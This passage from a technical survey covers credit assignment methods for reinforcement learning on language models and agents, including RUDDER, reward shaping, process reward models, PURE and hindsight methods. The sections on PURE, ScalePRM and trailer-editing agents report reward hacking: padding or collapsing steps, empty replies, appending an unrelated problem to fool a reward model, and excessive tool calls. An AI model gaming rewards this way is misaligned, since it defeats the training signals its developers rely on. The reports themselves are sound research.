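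5. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning or PPO trains on the new rewards instead of the old ones.

In the A/B example, a perfect predictor that starts from 0 outputs 0.8 after A, 0.8 after the formatting token and 1 after a right answer. The new rewards are 0.8, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the actual reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, they are 0.8, 0 and −0.8, which add up to 0. Subtracting the prompt's value of 0.5 from the first reward turns these numbers into the exact advantages.

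The correction in step 4 keeps the total right no matter how bad the predictor is. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Return-equivalent processes therefore have the same optimal policies.

That condition is weak, since leaving the whole reward on the last step also satisfies it. The ideal redistribution gives each step the difference between consecutive action values:

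E[new reward at step t] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

The rewards still to come after step t then add up to the final return minus Q(sₜ, aₜ). Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the expected final return, so this sum is zero on average. In the example, the formatting token after A earns a reward of 0, and the answer earns +0.2 with probability 0.8 or −0.8 with probability 0.2, which also averages 0. An agent can therefore judge an action by averaging its immediate reward, without bootstrapping, and randomness in later steps does not affect the estimate.

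The formula also works sensibly in random environments. If a network request times out, the drop in expected return becomes part of the reward for the agent's next action. The drop is the same whichever action the agent chooses, so it adds noise without favouring any action.

Finding the differences between action values is the credit assignment problem. RUDDER restates it as supervised learning, and errors in its predictor bias the immediate rewards just as a critic's errors bias bootstrapped credit.

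A network can predict the return accurately and still be useless for assigning credit. If the final state shows everything that happened, the network can predict the return from that state alone and ignore the earlier action that caused it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, and they avoid it by feeding the LSTM the differences between consecutive states, so that later inputs do not repeat earlier events.

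### Delayed rewards and Atari

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three small tasks, each aimed at a weakness of one rival method. In the first, a grid world, an agent can collect small rewards by running away from a bomb or visit the bomb for a 50% chance of 1,000 points at the end. TD learning struggles because the delayed reward has to travel back through many states. The second task has one meaningful choice followed by random events, which add so much noise that Monte Carlo learning struggles. In the third, starting with a move up and then right brings −50 at once and +150 after 20 steps, while any other start brings +50 at once and nothing later.

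Over 100 trials, RUDDER needed the fewest episodes to reach 90% of the best return on every task and at every delay, with p-values below 10⁻⁸. Its lead over TD with traces grew exponentially with the delay. These were tabular problems designed to have long delays, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it matters.

The Atari results are much closer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO and trained on 52 games for 200 million frames each. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO alone on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score on 29 games and PPO on 23, a split that chance could easily produce. The gains were largest on games with long delays, such as Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steer the ball. The researchers warn that the method may not help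 when rewards arrive promptly, that redistribution can create spurious rewards, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. On Atari, they limited the LSTM to chunks of 500 frames.

### Potential-based shaping

An older result explains why so much freedom in placing rewards does no harm. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to add extra rewards to a task without changing its best policy. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 once the episode has ended. At each step, add

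γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

to the reward. Over a whole episode of T steps, with the usual discounting, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every term except the first and last cancels, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which equals −Φ(s₀) because Φ(s_T) = 0. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change. Summing from a later state s lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action, so the advantages do not change either.

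On text, RUDDER's redistributed rewards are a case of potential-based reward shaping. If the return predictor is the potential Φ, γ is 1 and the checker's reward stays at the end, each token before the last gets the change in the prediction, and the last gets the actual reward minus the previous prediction. These are exactly RUDDER's rewards, apart from a constant for the prompt. In other environments, the LSTM's prediction may depend on history that the current state omits, in which case it is not strictly a potential. On text it is, because the state is the prefix, which contains the whole history.

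Arjona-Medina and colleagues objected that shaping keeps the original delayed reward and uses a fixed potential, so learning can still be exponentially slow. This is a fair criticism of potentials chosen in advance. But if Φ is the current policy's value function, the last reward becomes R − V, which averages to zero, and shaping reaches the same ideal as RUDDER.

The telescoping sum also limits what redistribution can achieve. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards from a token to the end of the rollout add up to R − Φ(prefix), so training on this full sum only subtracts a baseline. A trainer with a critic gains a little more, because the critic only has to learn V − Φ, but a perfect critic would produce the same TD errors with or without shaping. Redistribution on text therefore works like a second critic, or a head start for the first one, and helps only as far as Φ is accurate.

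### Other ways to split a return

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, criticise RUDDER for focusing on predicting the return accurately and paying little attention to how credit is distributed. They group most of RUDDER's successors into a second family, which learns a reward for each state and action directly, by least squares, so that an episode's rewards add up to its return. They think these methods take too little account of the order of events.

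Two successors simplify the problem further. RRD fits the return from a random subset of the steps, which takes less compute on long episodes. IRCR spreads the return evenly over all steps. This can work in games, where the same state and action recur in good and bad episodes, so averaging across episodes can separate good actions from bad ones. In text, prefixes do not recur, so spreading the return evenly is equivalent to assigning credit from the outcome alone.

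Lin and colleagues' method, Diaster, cuts each episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network so that its scores for the two parts add up to the return. The credit for a step is the network's score for the episode up to and including that step, minus its score for the episode up to the step before. A second network then learns the average of these differences for each state and action. Diaster learned faster and reached better policies than the earlier methods on simulated robots and mazes in which the only reward came at the end.

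The least-squares approach has a weakness on text. Each prefix contains everything before it, so a model could fit the data perfectly by assigning the full reward to the last token and 0 to every other token, which is another case of explaining away. SPA-RL, a 2025 method for language model agents, belongs to the same family. It trains a progress estimator whose scores for each step should add up to the final outcome. Matching the total doesn't determine which step deserved the credit, so the result depends on what the network learns most easily.

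### Token rewards from a reward model

Training on human preferences already produces a reward model that predicts a final score. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this model to redistribute reward without any further training. It scores every partial response and gives each token the change in score that results from adding it. In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The complete answer scores 0.8, and the opening "Yes" gets the largest share because it settles most of the answer. The token rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone, so this is potential-based shaping with the reward model as Φ.

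With LLaMA-7B on a question-answering dataset, RED raised PPO's average reward score from 1.5 to 3.5. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the PPO model to the starting model in 33.5% of comparisons and the RED model in 59.5%. RED's advantage was smaller with Llama 3 8B. It raised the win rate from 38.0% to 44.5% but also the loss rate from 25.5% to 31.5%, so the margin between them barely changed. On summarisation with the same model, RED's win rate was level with PPO's.

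RED also improved results less with RLOO than with PPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's dependence on good and varied samples, but a simpler explanation is possible. If RLOO scores each response by the sum of its token rewards, that sum differs from the ordinary score only by the prompt's score. The baseline removes this difference, so RED would have no effect.

To test robustness, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward and corrected the total at the last token. PPO with these noisy rewards still beat ordinary PPO. The test covers random errors, which average out, but not the systematic errors that reward models make on partial text, such as the length bias behind PPO's collapse on long reasoning. The researchers do not expect RED to work well on mathematics or code without specialised data.

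### Step labels: value or correctness

For reasoning tasks, researchers built process reward models, which read a problem and a partial solution and score the latest step directly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of training label, with different implications for credit assignment.

Math-Shepherd, from 2023, uses value labels. For each step, it samples several continuations and records how often they reach the right answer, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value but takes considerable computation. PRM800K, a dataset from OpenAI researchers, instead uses correctness labels from people who marked 800,000 steps as right or wrong. As Liu and colleagues note, a correct step need not make a correct final answer more likely. For example, a true but irrelevant lemma doesn't raise the chance of a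 correct answer, and a slip barely lowers it if the model usually notices and repairs the mistake.

The difference affects how models perform on ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether they can find the earliest wrong step in a solution. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score (a combined accuracy on right and wrong solutions) of 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd model and 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K. The gap is partly because the benchmark measures correctness, which Math-Shepherd's labels were not meant to capture.

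A value label is a potential, so credit comes from the difference between neighbouring labels. In the A/B example, the labels after the three tokens of a successful rollout are 0.8, 0.8 and 1. Using them directly as rewards gives a total of 2.6 for an outcome worth 1, including 0.8 for a formatting token that had no effect. Subtracting the previous label from each one gives that token the correct reward of 0. StepWiser, a more recent process reward model, similarly learns to score each chunk by the relative change in success rate.

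Correctness labels cannot be fixed this way, because they estimate neither a value nor a change in value. Zhang treats all process reward scores as proxies for credit unless they have been calibrated against newly sampled continuations or a controlled intervention.

### Implicit process rewards

One kind of process reward adds up correctly by construction. Start with a reference model p and a copy q, and define the score of a complete response y as

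score(y) = β log( q(y) / p(y) )

where β is a constant. The trainer adjusts q until this score separates right answers from wrong ones, so it needs only the checker's verdicts on complete responses. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the score splits into one term per token, β times the log of the ratio between q's and p's probability for that token. Liu and colleagues describe these terms as process rewards that the model learns without step labels.

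They are more than an arbitrary split. Suppose p continues writing from some prefix. Averaged over all continuations, the ratio q/p of the continuation is Σ p · (q/p) = Σ q = 1. Therefore

exp( score(prefix) / β ) = average of exp( score(y) / β ) over p's continuations

The running total at a prefix is thus a kind of expected final score, weighted towards better outcomes, and each token's reward is the change in that total. This is RUDDER's construction with the predictor built into a language model. Splitting the same text into more steps cannot raise the total. However, the expectation is over the reference model's continuations rather than the current policy's, and the final score is learned, so the policy may still exploit it.

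PRIME (2025) trains a policy on such rewards together with the checker's verdicts. Its results are close to those of outcome-only training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 48.9% over five mathematics benchmarks for a 7B model trained with PRIME, against 48.0% for one trained on final answers alone. Rahman and colleagues report 43.6% and 43.9%, respectively, on a different set of six benchmarks. Neither comparison used identical training set-ups, so differences this small are weak evidence for either method.

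### Scores that do not telescope

Most process rewards are plain quality scores. When a trainer adds them up, the total depends on how the model divides its work into steps. Three good steps at 0.9 each add up to 2.7, while the same work written as six steps scores 5.4. The table compares three ways of combining scores, with 0.9 for a good step and 0.1 for a wrong one.

| Rule | 3 good steps | Same work in 6 steps | 3 steps, 1 wrong | 6 steps, 1 wrong |
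|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Summing step scores can rank a flawed six-step solution above a correct three-step one. Averaging removes the reward for length, but a model can still dilute a mistake by surrounding it with easy steps. Of these three methods, only taking the minimum is unaffected by how the solution is divided into steps in both cases. Scoring each step by its change in value and summing the changes would also be unaffected, since the intermediate values cancel.

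### PURE and the minimum rule

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the average score on the five benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

In one training example that illustrates the cause, the model wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, some of them wrong. Under the summed rule, the planning steps received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit, including a correct one that came before the first error. Updates like this teach the model to plan and never solve the problem.

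Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If w is the lowest-scoring step of n, the return from step t is

G(t) = min(rₜ, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, then sums as usual. As the weighting sharpens, the sum approaches the minimum score. On the same example, all nine steps got negative credit, with the most negative at the first wrong step.

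PURE trained stably for more than 200 steps. It averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks with process rewards alone, against 48.3% with verifiable rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. This average needs careful interpretation, because 4.5 of its 5 points over verifiable rewards alone come from one small test, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

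The minimum rule cannot reward a recovery, since a model that makes an error, notices it and corrects it still has the error's low score as its return. The rule also favours short responses, because an additional step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In every run with process rewards alone, the model eventually began to exploit the scorer. In the main experiment this began at training step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The responses had shrunk to phrases such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without knowing whether anything follows. The minimum rule probably contributed, because it does not penalize leaving out the work.

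Changing the baseline led to another exploit. When the trainer subtracted an average step reward at every step, responses with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write one very long step.

### Step inflation and step reduction

Rahman and colleagues encountered both kinds of exploit in one project. Their process reward model, ScalePRM, writes a rationale for each step, judges the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They trained it on labels from 16 independent machine checks per solution, without human labels or reference answers, and then used it in several ways as the reward source for GRPO.

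One version set the reward to 0.6 for a favourable verdict plus 0.4 times the share of steps that the model judged correct. A solution with one flawed step out of four earns 0.30 from the second part, while one with one flawed step out of twenty earns 0.38. The policy learned to exploit this difference by adding steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 but took 39 steps on the same problem at training step 270, when it broke simple additions into several intermediate calculations. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. Of the four rewards they compared, this one gave the lowest accuracy.

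Another version gave each of a solution's K steps a reward of +1/K or −1/K, subtracted the average over all steps in the group, and credited each step with the sum of the results from that step to the end. The model learned to pack entire solutions into one step. Rahman and colleagues explain that a single correct step earns the full 1/1, while several steps earn diluted amounts. Subtracting the average adds to the effect because it happens once per step. If the average is 0.1, then before scaling, a correct one-step solution totals 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and a correct five-step solution totals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The same penalty on the number of steps led PURE's model to write a single step.

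A third version kept the ordinary GRPO advantage only on steps whose judgement agreed with the outcome, so that correct steps in failed solutions were not penalized. It scored highest, averaging 44.0% over three benchmarks, against 41.1% for using the verdict alone. But without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led to inflation. Long solutions were hard for the reward model to judge, so it marked few of their steps as wrong and the filter stopped working.

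Using only the reward model's verdict on the whole solution is outcome-only credit with a learned checker. It still averaged 47.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a checker given the true answers, so most of ScalePRM's benefit came from better evidence about whole solutions and only a small part from assigning credit to steps. The policy could also exploit the verdict. Without a strict answer format, it appended an unrelated problem that it could already solve, and the reward model approved the solution because of the addition. Rewards reached the maximum within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell almost to zero.

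### Process rewards in long agent tasks

Splitting steps is not the only way to earn process reward without finishing the job. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, using tools to inspect footage, select and order shots, set cut points and add sound and transitions. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn. The credit for a turn was

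A = A_outcome + λ · A_process

where A_outcome is the GRPO advantage of the whole rollout and A_process compares the turn's score with those of other rollouts at the same turn number. The weight λ (unrelated to the λ of the previous section) was 0.5.

Early on, the process reward encouraged useful habits such as looking at the footage before cutting it. After update 30, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The final model averaged 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for outcome-only GRPO. It ran out of budget before delivering a result in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3% for outcome-only GRPO. The reward formula may explain this. Each inspection received credit for looking sensible on its own, while the penalty for running out of budget appeared only in the outcome term, which all turns of the rollout shared. Under a telescoping reward, later negative rewards would have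 cancelled the credit for inspections in a failed rollout.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a version that reduced λ from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Average score, all tasks | Score on the longest task type | Rollouts cut off by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
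| Process reward, decayed weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

The decay gave the best overall result, and nearly all of its lead over outcome-only training came from the longest task type. The untrained model's rollouts mixed good and bad turns the most on those tasks, and a single reward shared by every turn is least informative when turns are mixed. On the three shorter types, which averaged 30 to 40 turns, the two methods scored about the same (0.568 and 0.559).

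Decaying the process reward has no guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. It works because the last 20 updates optimise the outcome alone and the model keeps the behaviour it learned earlier. Zhao and colleagues also chose when to decay after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and their test set has only 81 tasks from six films. The result supports using process rewards as temporary guidance, but another task would probably need a different schedule.

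### Conserving credit from actions to tokens

Fixing the total in advance rules out these schemes, and a method for agents can do so at two levels. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, first decide how much credit each action of a multi-turn episode deserves and then how to spread it over the action's tokens. Their method, FACTOR, works as follows:

1. It restores two intermediate states of an episode, samples four short continuations from each and uses their returns to train a small value head, an extra output that predicts the value of a state.
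2. It credits each action with its reward plus the change in predicted value. For this sum, it sets the value of the first state to the trainer's baseline b and the value of the final state to 0. The credits therefore add up to the return minus b, which is the advantage of the whole episode, even if the value head is badly wrong.
3. It shows a frozen copy of the model the environment's reply to the action and computes how much more or less likely this makes each token. These differences determine each token's share of the action's credit.
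4. It scales the shares so that the token multipliers average exactly 1 within each action and never fall below 0. The frozen copy can move credit between tokens but cannot change an action's average credit or reverse its sign.
5. It averages the loss over the tokens of each action before averaging over actions.

Without the last step, conservation would hold for the credits but not for their weights in the loss. If two actions both deserve a credit of 0.6, and one has six tokens and the other three, a loss that counts every token equally gives them weights of 3.6 and 1.8. Here, as with Rahman and colleagues' step counts, the amount of text affects the amount of credit.

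SERL is a similar method that lets the frozen copy's confidence change the total credit. On Qwen2.5-7B, FACTOR beat SERL by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, and it scored higher on every task with every random seed. FACTOR also needed 3.5 times as many environment interactions and 25% more time. When Ma and colleagues gave SERL the same number of GPU-hours, SERL still trailed by 1.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.8 on WebShop.

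Conservation fixes the sum of the credits but not how they are divided among actions. A value head that is wrong in the middle of an episode gives one action too much credit and the next too little by the same amount. In ablations by Ma and colleagues, replacing the action credits with one shared number lowered the ScienceWorld score by 3.5 points, and shuffling the credits among the actions lowered it by 4.0, so misplaced credit did no better there than equal credit. Spreading credit evenly over tokens lowered the score by 2.1 points on ScienceWorld but did not lower it on ALFWorld.

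## Hindsight credit assignment

Hindsight credit assignment starts from a finished rollout, whereas a critic predicts the reward from an unfinished one. The method estimates the probability that the policy took an action given the result that followed, and compares it with the probability the policy gave that action beforehand. An action gets credit if it is more common among successes than among all rollouts.

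*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney et al., 2019) proposed the method to address two weaknesses of earlier ones. Eligibility traces use recency as a rule of thumb for relevance, and ordinary value estimates for an action use only rollouts that contain it.

### The hindsight distribution

Write h(a | s, z) for the probability that the policy took action a in state s, given that the rollout from s earned the return z. Bayes' rule gives

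h(a | s, z) = π(a | s) · P(z | s, a) / P(z | s)

so π(a | s) / h(a | s, z) equals P(z | s) / P(z | s, a). The value of s is the sum of z · P(z | s) over all possible returns. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(z | s, a) turns this sum into an average over the rollouts that took a:

V(s) = E[ z · π(a | s) / h(a | s, z) ], over rollouts that took a in s

The action value Q(s, a) is the plain average of z over the same rollouts. Subtracting one from the other gives the return-conditioned formula:

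A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, z)) · z ], over rollouts that took a in s

In the A/B example, 80% of successful rollouts begin with A, although the policy writes A only half the time. A therefore gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 in a successful rollout, and 0 in a failed one because the return is 0. Rollouts that begin with A succeed 80% of the time, so A's average credit is +0.3, the exact advantage. B begins the other 20% of successful rollouts, so its credit in each is 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5. Only a fifth of B's rollouts succeed, so its average credit is −0.3. The formatting token c appears in half of successful rollouts and half of all rollouts, so its credit is always zero.

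When the reward is 0 or 1, the ratio h/π of hindsight probability to policy probability for an action in a successful rollout equals the prefix's value after the action divided by its value before the action. On text, a perfect hindsight distribution therefore contains the same information as a perfect critic, so the method helps only if the hindsight distribution is easier to learn than the critic.

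The formula also requires every possible return to remain possible after the action, which isn't true for the answer token. A wrong answer always earns 0, so the formula gives it a credit of 0 instead of −0.8. After A, the average update to the answer's logit is 0.032, a fifth of its correct size.

Another form of the result avoids this problem by averaging over all rollouts from s, whichever action they took:

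Q(s, a) = E[ z · h(a | s, z) / π(a | s) ], over all rollouts from s

For A this is 1.6 · 0.5 = 0.8, and for a wrong answer the ratio is 0, which is also correct. One rollout now updates the estimate for every possible action. But this requires the hindsight probabilities of tokens the model did not write, and a language model has tens of thousands of those at each step.

### Small tasks and known difficulties

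Harutyunyan and colleagues also defined a version that conditions on a later state instead of the return, and compared both versions with an ordinary policy gradient on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs. One task was a chain in which every state offers a shortcut to the goal. The state-conditioned version learned to take the shortcut faster, and estimated the shortcut's advantage well even when the policy rarely took it. In another task, an early choice decided whether the final reward was +1 or −1, and the rewards in between were noisy. The state-conditioned version performed best despite the noise, while the return-conditioned one did no better than the policy gradient because it had to model the noise. The last task was a single choice between two actions with overlapping rewards, and both versions learned faster than the policy gradient. When the researchers hid which state the action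 had led to, only the return-conditioned version still learned faster. They left larger problems to future work.

One difficulty in scaling up hindsight credit assignment is learning h. A classifier can learn h by predicting the action from the state and the outcome, but its target changes whenever the policy changes, and hard problems supply few successes to learn from. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies learning from limited data as an open question for the method.

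Small probabilities in the ratio cause more trouble. Suppose B succeeded only 1% of the time. B would then make up about 1.2% of successes and receive a credit of −39.5 for each one. The average credit is still correct, but if the classifier estimated 0.5% instead of 1.2%, the credit would be −99. Even with exact probabilities, the return-conditioned formula gives the first token in the original example a slightly noisier update than outcome-only credit (a variance of 0.048 against 0.04). *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) focuses on estimating the ratio stably.

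Finally, the later information can reveal the action. In text, every later prefix contains all earlier tokens, so a classifier that reads a later prefix gives probability 1 to the token the model wrote and 0 to all others. The estimated Q is then R/π for the written token and 0 for the rest, and the policy gradient reduces to R · ∇log π, which is REINFORCE and assigns credit from the outcome alone.

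### Separating skill from luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) deals with leaks by restricting what hindsight may contain. In its example, Alice plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is very good. An ordinary baseline is the result expected with an average teammate, so Alice gets credit for the win. Megan's skill was unknown before the game but did not depend on how Alice played, so the baseline may include it afterwards. The expected result then rises towards a win, and Alice's credit falls towards zero.

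More generally, a baseline can use any information Φ from the whole rollout that is independent of the action given the state. The update using R − V(s, Φ) is then unbiased, and the average square of R − V(s, Φ) is never larger than that of R − V(s).

In the A/B example, Φ could be the random number u between 0 and 1 that determines the answer. The answer is right after A if u is below 0.8, and after B if u is below 0.2. When u is below 0.2, both choices succeed, so the baseline is 1 and the credit is 0. When u is above 0.8, both fail and the credit is also 0. The choice matters only in the remaining 60% of cases, where A gets +0.5 and B gets −0.5. The average credit for A is +0.3, and the variance of the update drops from 0.04 to 0.015.

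In practice, the trainer isn't given such a number, so Mesnard and colleagues train a network to extract Φ from the rollout. One loss trains Φ to predict the return. Another penalises the network when a classifier can use Φ to guess the action. If this penalty is too weak, the baseline accounts for the whole reward, so every action gets zero credit and the agent behaves as if its actions made no difference, which the researchers compare to learned helplessness.

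They tested the method in a grid world where the agent picks up a key, then collects apples, then opens a door with the key for a reward of 1. When the apples were worth either 1 or 10 each, chosen at random for each episode, the new method quickly learned to fetch the key. An ordinary actor-critic needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and both versions of Harutyunyan and colleagues' method did worse than the new method. With fixed apple rewards, the actor-critic and the new method both solved the task, but the older hindsight methods still struggled, probably because of errors in their learned classifiers. On a simpler task with very little noise, the new method mistakenly attributed some of the reward to chance because Φ still contained traces of the action.

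For language model agents, Φ might indicate whether a website was down during the episode. It would have to exclude outages that the agent caused, for example by sending too many requests.

### Contribution to the reward

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, keep the ratio but change what it conditions on. Their method, COCOA, measures how much an action contributes to obtaining a later reward, instead of to reaching the particular state where the reward arrived. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes that this reduces the spurious credit of the state-conditioned version. With U as a description of the rewarding event, often just the reward itself, the contribution is

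w(s, a, U) = P(U | s, a) / P(U | s) − 1

For a right answer, w is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = +0.6 for A, −0.6 for B and 0 for the formatting token. Half of all rollouts succeed, so the average credits are +0.3, −0.3 and 0. The calculation uses only whether the response succeeded, not its wording, so the later text cannot reveal which token was sampled.

COCOA needs a learned model of contributions for every alternative action, and its credits do not add up to the reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) checks COCOA against a list of causal criteria and finds that it gives no credit to non-causal actions but may also give none to some actions that had an effect.

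### Prompting the model with the outcome

A language model can skip the separate classifier, because it can read the outcome in its prompt and assign a probability to any action. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, built HCAPO on this idea. After each episode, it works as follows:

1. It adds the successful final state to the prompt at each turn and computes the model's average log-probability per token for the action it took. Dividing by a temperature of 5 and exponentiating gives a hindsight score.
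2. It divides each score by the average score in the episode, then clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. The quotient stands in for h/π.
3. It multiplies the quotient by the episode's discounted reward, and normalises the product across the group at each turn number.
4. It sets negative results in successful episodes to zero, and adds the rest to the GRPO advantage with a weight of 1.

The rest of the training objective is the same as GRPO's. Step 2 is a loose approximation because the denominator is an average over other actions instead of the policy's probability for this action.

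*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) restores the missing denominator. It scores each action with and without the observed outcome in the prompt and divides the first score by the second. It then divides this ratio by the episode average, clips it to the same range, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. RELACE compares these products among actions from matching states, as GiGPO does, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage with the same protection for successful episodes.

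The table applies both rules to the successful rollout A, c, right, treating each token as an action and assuming the model's hindsight scores are perfect. It leaves out HCAPO's temperature.

| | A | c | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio h/π | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| HCAPO | 1.04 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| RELACE | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

RELACE ranks the tokens correctly, but HCAPO ranks the answer above the choice of A. HCAPO also favours routine actions. If the model had written c with probability 0.99, c's ratio would rise to 1.06 and A's would fall to 0.86, even though c still has no effect.

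Multiplying the ratio by the episode's own reward also counts the action's effect twice. The h/π formula holds for an average over all rollouts from s, but both methods apply it to rollouts that took the action. With exact ratios, A's estimated value would be 1.6 · 0.8 = 1.28, above the maximum reward.

The reported gains over GRPO are nevertheless large. With Qwen2.5-7B, HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, against 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. GiGPO was about level with HCAPO, at 90.8% and 72.8%, though Feng and colleagues' own WebShop result for GiGPO is slightly higher than HCAPO's. Sharing credit between neighbouring turns raised HCAPO's ALFWorld result to 96.9%. Scoring took only 8.3% of training time because the model generates no new text during this step.

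With the 1.5B model, Tan and colleagues raised the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%. This changes the whole added term, including the discounted reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the hindsight ratio. The agents also finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. Tan and colleagues attribute this to hindsight penalising redundant actions, but discounting alone also favours shorter episodes.

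RELACE scored 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop with the 1.5B model, compared with 90.9% and 73.8% for GiGPO. Its 10.9-point lead over HCAPO on WebShop is weak evidence that it is the better method, because Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the baselines from two earlier papers. GRPO scores 71.4% in their table but 56.8% in Tan and colleagues' experiments, so differences in set-up can change the score by more than the claimed gain.

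The WebShop ablation is more informative. Weighting rewards by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, while the full method, which also uses the original score, gave 79.4%. This supports including the denominator. Weighting an action's own reward but not the rewards of competing actions gave 60.9%, which is worse than using no hindsight.

Different discount factors also confound this comparison, since RELACE uses γ = 0.6 and the GiGPO baseline uses 0.95. At 0.6, finishing one step sooner multiplies the reward by 1.67, while two clipped hindsight weights can differ by at most a factor of 1.5. Part of RELACE's lead over GiGPO may therefore come from a strong preference for short episodes.

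### Self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation applies the same comparison to every token. The model writes a response, and a copy with extra information, the teacher, reads the response and gives its own probability for each token. The training loss adds up, over the response,

log π(token | prefix) − log π(token | prefix, extra information)

Minimising the loss moves the model towards what a copy of it with extra information would have written. In SDPO the extra information is feedback on the attempt, and in other versions it is the correct answer. Like a privileged critic, this copy, the teacher, uses information the policy will lack at test time.

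If the teacher's probabilities were exact hindsight probabilities given success, the negative of each term would be log(h/π). For the sequence A, c, right, these numbers are +0.47, 0 and +0.22, which add up to log 2. The sum telescopes because each number is the change in log V, where V is the value of the prefix, so this is potential-based shaping with log V as the potential. A student that copied such a teacher would write A 80% of the time and then always answer correctly, which is the same as imitating its own successes.

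Pure self-distillation, however, removes the checker's reward from the objective, so the teacher's errors go directly into the policy. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps GRPO and uses the teacher, which sees the ground truth, only to adjust GRPO's advantage. Wherever the student diverges sharply from the teacher, GEAR groups the following tokens into a segment, up to the next point of high uncertainty, and gives the whole segment the weight of its first token. Tokens that diverge from the teacher get less of the reward in a successful response and more of the blame in a failed one. The weights range only from 0.9 to 1.1.

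Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each approach:

| Training | ToolSandbox (tool use) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.4% | 45.8% | 72.5% |
| Self-distillation alone | 27.9% | 36.3% | 78.3% |
| Self-distillation plus reward | 33.7% | 39.6% | 74.6% |
| GRPO | 34.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% |
| GEAR | 42.3% | 50.3% | 80.2% |

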